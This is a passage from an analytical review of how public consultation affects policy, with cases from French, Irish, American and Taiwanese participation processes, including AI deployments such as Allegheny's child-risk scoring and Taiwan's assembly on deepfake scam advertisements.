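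Companies may do better because they send detailed objections backed by data, or because they can afford to sue. They may also have talked to officials in private, in which case their written comments repeat requests the agency had already heard. The study cannot fully separate these explanations.

Keith Naughton, Celeste Schmid and colleagues found in *Understanding Commenter Influence During Agency Rule Development* (2009) that comments can affect the content of a rule before the agency has proposed it. By the time most people see a draft, the agency has made many choices and would have to defend any large change.

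The American call for comments on open-weight AI models led to a report rather than a regulation, so these legal duties did not apply. That helps explain why the agency could publish its conclusions without showing what the comments had changed. A future regulation on AI would give contributors more legal protection, although companies would probably still be better able to use it.

### A large promise in France and a precise one in Ireland

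France and Ireland both asked ordinary people to deal with a question that had divided politicians. The two governments promised very different things.

| | French Citizens' Convention for the Climate | Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 150 people chosen by lot | 99 people recruited to match the population, with a judge in the chair |
| Meetings | October 2019 to June 2020 | November 2016 to April 2017 |
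| Task | Find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030 | Recommend whether to change the constitution's near-total ban on abortion |
| Promise | The president would send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or ministers | A parliamentary committee would examine the report, and the government would answer each recommendation |
| Outcome | 149 proposals, many of them later weakened or dropped | A referendum in May 2018, in which 66.4% voted to lift the ban |

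President Emmanuel Macron's promise sounded stronger than Ireland's, and lawyers helped the convention's members write proposals that could go directly into law. But no statute bound Macron to his promise, and days after the convention finished he rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministries and parliament then reworked the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half.

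Whether France adopted the flight proposal depends on whether partial adoption counts. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. Counts that include partial adoption are far higher. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their work. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

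The Irish parliament's resolution creating the assembly required the government to respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, to say when it expected to hold it. This made it hard to leave recommendations unanswered, though nobody was obliged to agree with them. A committee of both houses examined the assembly's report during 2017, and the referendum took place 13 months after the assembly's final vote.

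The comparison suggests that a precise promise works better than a grand one, but the cases also differed in other ways. The Irish assembly's main question about abortion had one legal remedy, whereas the French convention made 149 demands on many ministries and industries. Irish politicians could not change the constitution without a referendum. They also faced strong pressure for change from a long campaign and from public anger over the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, whom a hospital had refused a termination during a miscarriage.

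The assembly's influence is easier to see in the details of the law than in the referendum result. In RTÉ's exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so the assembly probably changed few minds directly. But 64% of the assembly's members backed access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, which was further than most leading politicians had been willing to go. The law that followed allows abortion on those terms up to 12 weeks.

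The Irish government had also promised to respond to recommendations from the earlier Convention on the Constitution, but only a few had reached a referendum by the end of 2018. Voters approved same-sex marriage and rejected a lower minimum age for presidents. A duty to reply can keep a recommendation from being dropped unnoticed, but it does not ensure that the recommendation is adopted.

Many assemblies report to authorities that have no duty to reply. In 2024 about 424,000 people contributed to an online exercise in Germany on fighting disinformation, and more than 120 assembly members turned its 3,300 proposals into recommendations. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens' Assembly Forum against Fakes submits report to Federal Minister*, the interior minister said her ministry would evaluate how far it could use the recommendations in its current work, which did not commit her to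 adopting any of them.

### What participation looks like in AI projects

Researchers have done much less to measure how participation affects AI systems. The most comprehensive survey is *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), in which Fernando Delgado, Stephen Yang and colleagues examined about 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They placed projects on a scale of four roles, in which people are consulted about a system, included in some design choices, treated as collaborators, or given ownership of the system and the decisions about it.

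*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that most of the projects consulted communities, using them as informants or proxies. A proxy is someone who speaks for the people affected, such as a social worker who tells designers what families need. Proxies can be well informed and are easier to recruit, but they may not object to the same things as the people they speak for. A social worker whose agency will use the software is less likely than the families to demand that nobody build it.

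The review covers only published research, so it misses company projects that never led to a paper and community projects whose members had no reason to write one. Like Arnstein's ladder, it classifies the role people had, which does not show whether they changed anything.

A project in Montréal comes close to collaboration. Thirty community organisations worked with researchers for two years, and the results included 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces on criteria such as inclusivity. The researchers used the comparisons to retrain an image generator. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that residents preferred the retrained model 700 times, the original 300 times and neither 1,100 times.

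Residents who had a preference chose the retrained model 70% of the time, but more than half of all judgments were neutral. Mushkani argues that planners should treat the neutral answers as information about unsettled values rather than force them into a preference. The project changed a model in a way many residents noticed, but comparing images cannot show whether a better picture of an inclusive square changes what the city builds.

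### How official records filter out refusal

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why agencies keep consulting people and then deploying their systems largely unchanged. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify people and places into categories that officials can administer. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses its categories, such as attendance or feedback themes, before anyone speaks. The objections that would restrict the agency most, such as "do not build this", often fit none of these categories.

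They call this the legibility trap. It can happen without bad faith, because an official can record every meeting conscientiously and still have no place to enter a refusal. More detailed forms will not help if they use the same categories. Laws that require participation can have the same defect, since an agency has to document its compliance.

To test the idea, Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American cases. Both coded every document and settled their differences by discussion. They noted where members of the public appeared in each document, whether they appeared as speakers or only as numbers, which words described their contributions, and how the agency justified its decision. They also looked for objections made elsewhere that the official documents left out.

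Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software to score families' risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six project meetings. An evaluation lists the outside participants as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that recorded affected families as participants, and none in which the county considered the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's ethical review focused mainly on whether the predictions were accurate.

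However, the people who built the tool did hear from affected families. The objection comes from a 2019 study of families' views, co-authored by Rhema Vaithianathan, who was also the lead author of the report on the tool's development. The study appeared three years after the county began using the tool, so it is not evidence of early participation, but it shows that people can know about an objection that never enters the official file. Pandey and Saxena's method also has a gap here, because they say they included one community-written document for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny.

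Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or city council approval. Three years later, as the council considered extending the contract, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council approved the extension. Pandey and Saxena argue that a challenge to the whole system was treated as one preference to weigh against another.

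This case fits the theory less well than they suggest. Petty's refusal entered the discussion, and the council overruled it. Their source for the exchange is a report by the radio station WDET, so it cannot show what the city's own record kept or removed. They also collected a draft and a final version of the 2019 police policy on facial recognition but do not report comparing them. That comparison could matter because the policy adopted that September barred using the technology on live video, which earlier rules had allowed.

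A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. After years of campaigning, she described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat that exhaustion as a harm in its own right. They argue that officials wear down people's ability to act politically by repeatedly collecting testimony without giving a real answer.

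Oakland, California, had the best result of the cases compared. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. The council must now consider the commission's advice before it approves surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safeguarded. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal written into law in advance, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reports.

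The commission can only advise, and only the elected council can refuse a purchase. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents it had requested. Pandey and Saxena do not count how many purchases the council refused or changed because of the commission's advice. The council's 2019 ban on city use of facial recognition would be better evidence of an effect if San Francisco had not passed a similar ban two months earlier, since a regional campaign may explain both.

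Analysis of documents can show what officials wrote and which objections they left out, but not what they would have decided if they had written something else. Pandey and Saxena chose three cases because they differed, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common the trap is. With only one partial success to study, they also cannot tell which of the four conditions caused it, or whether the campaign that produced all four would have restrained the police anyway.

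Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a well-designed process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority. But they took Oakland officials' resistance to the law as the same trap in a new place. If both the success and its problems count in favour of the theory, the three cases do not test it very severely.

### Taiwan's assembly and the advertising law

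Taiwan seems to have the best example of an assembly on AI that quickly changed the law. In early 2024, scammers were filling Taiwanese social media with deepfake advertisements, including some in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang seemed to promote a cryptocurrency giveaway. Audrey Tang's ministry invited randomly selected residents to an online assembly. In SayIt's *Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025), Tang says that participants proposed labelling advertisements as probable scams unless the endorser had digitally signed them, and making platforms liable for harm from unsigned ones.

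Tang also describes a proposal to slow connections to a platform that refused liability. Within four months of the assembly, the legislature passed a digital signature law and an anti-fraud law, according to Tang's account on archive.tw (2025). No party had a majority, but Tang says legislators acted quickly once they saw what the public wanted.

*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' own results page, reports that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages (Tang says 100,000) and received 1,760 usable replies. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met in 44 online groups. About 88% of them had been to college or university, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which would not correct for the differences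 in education or computer use.

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics for the assembly, none focused on advertising: whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. The ministry's summary of the recommendations mentions large fines and the suspension of harmful AI systems, but not signed advertisements, compensation for scam victims or slower connections. Some groups may well have discussed these measures, but the summary does not show that the assembly as a whole proposed them.

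Most participants also supported penalties before the discussion. Afterwards, support for substantial fines on platforms fell from 89.9% to 85.5%, and support for suspending harmful systems fell from 90.4% to 83.5%. The published comparison had no control group, so these small falls may have other causes. Participants also tended to agree with whatever they read. After the discussion, for example, 85.3% thought platforms should bear primary responsibility for the problem, and 86.2% thought the government should.

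Much of the law was already under way. In April 2023 the cabinet had approved a draft that would make platforms name the people behind investment advertisements and remove illegal ones, or share liability for victims' losses (Tseng and Huang, *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to “Three Anti-Scam Laws”*). By October, platforms had to remove suspected investment scams within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine (Taipei Times, 2023).

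Sixteen days before the assembly, Tang told legislators that the cabinet would soon review changes to the regulation of large advertising platforms. Tang also hoped that they would quickly pass amendments to the Electronic Signatures Act, which would make impersonation harder, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Legislators passed the amendments on 30 April, Fan reports in *The Third Reading of the Draft Amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act*. The assembly may have helped speed up the vote, but it cannot have prompted the bill, which was already waiting to be passed.

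The anti-fraud act has a similar history. The Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) states that the ministry drafted the act and three related laws to carry out the government's anti-fraud guidelines. The ministry dates the first version of those guidelines to July 2022. The government faced plenty of other pressure to act. Telephone and internet fraud reached a record of more than 20,000 cases in 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog.

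Some details did change between 2023 and 2024. The bill that the cabinet approved in May 2024 covered scam advertisements more generally. *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* (Chin) reports that it also required foreign platforms to have a legal representative in Taiwan and allowed the government to limit a platform's bandwidth for severe breaches. The bandwidth limit resembles the proposal Tang remembers and is the change that participation most plausibly influenced. A draft of the bill from early March 2024 could settle whether it did by showing if the limit was already there.

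When it announced the results, the Ministry of Digital Affairs promised only that participants' views would be "important references" for AI policy. It later said the results corresponded to the cabinet's draft act, a weaker claim than saying they produced it. On 17 April it discussed the results with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. Participedia, a database of participation projects, lists the assembly's impact as changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

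The act took effect on 31 July 2024, and the ministry soon designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply, according to Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024). Tang said in 2025 that deepfake advertisements had essentially disappeared. Meta reported removing 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). That figure shows that scammers kept trying, but it does not measure how many advertisements got through. Even if the law worked very well, that would not show that the assembly caused it.

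### Conditions that recur, and the evidence for them

The best evidence comes from Font and colleagues, who followed hundreds of proposals and found that costly ones were less likely to survive. Macron's outright refusal of the French convention's dividend tax fits this pattern. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies, where the main costs may come from delayed releases and lost customers. It would be reasonable to expect the same result, though a developer that adopts only cheap proposals has not shown that the public can restrain it.

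Outside pressure appears in nearly all the cases where participants gained real power. Residents in Oakland and abortion campaigners in Ireland campaigned for years, and angry residents forced most of the 1960s concessions that Arnstein recorded. The evidence is moderately strong because the pattern appears in such different places. But researchers tend to study conflicts that became famous, and pressure may change a decision with or without an assembly. France is a partial counterexample, because the yellow-vest protests helped bring about the climate convention but did not secure the adoption of its proposals.

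The case for binding follow-up rests on a few comparisons. Ireland and Oakland had written procedures, and both got further than places that relied on goodwill. It is also easier to catch a government breaking a specific promise than a vague one. But governments may bind themselves mainly when they already expect to act, in which case the promise reflects their intentions and doesn't cause the result. The American studies also show that business can still have more influence than everyone else when governments are required to consider comments.

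The evidence is weakest for the effect of independent organisers. Font and colleagues found that better-run processes had more success, but either a ministry or an independent body can run a process well or badly. France and Ireland both gave the people running the meetings some independence from government, yet their results differed greatly. Independence may affect whether the public trusts the recommendations more than whether anyone in power follows them.
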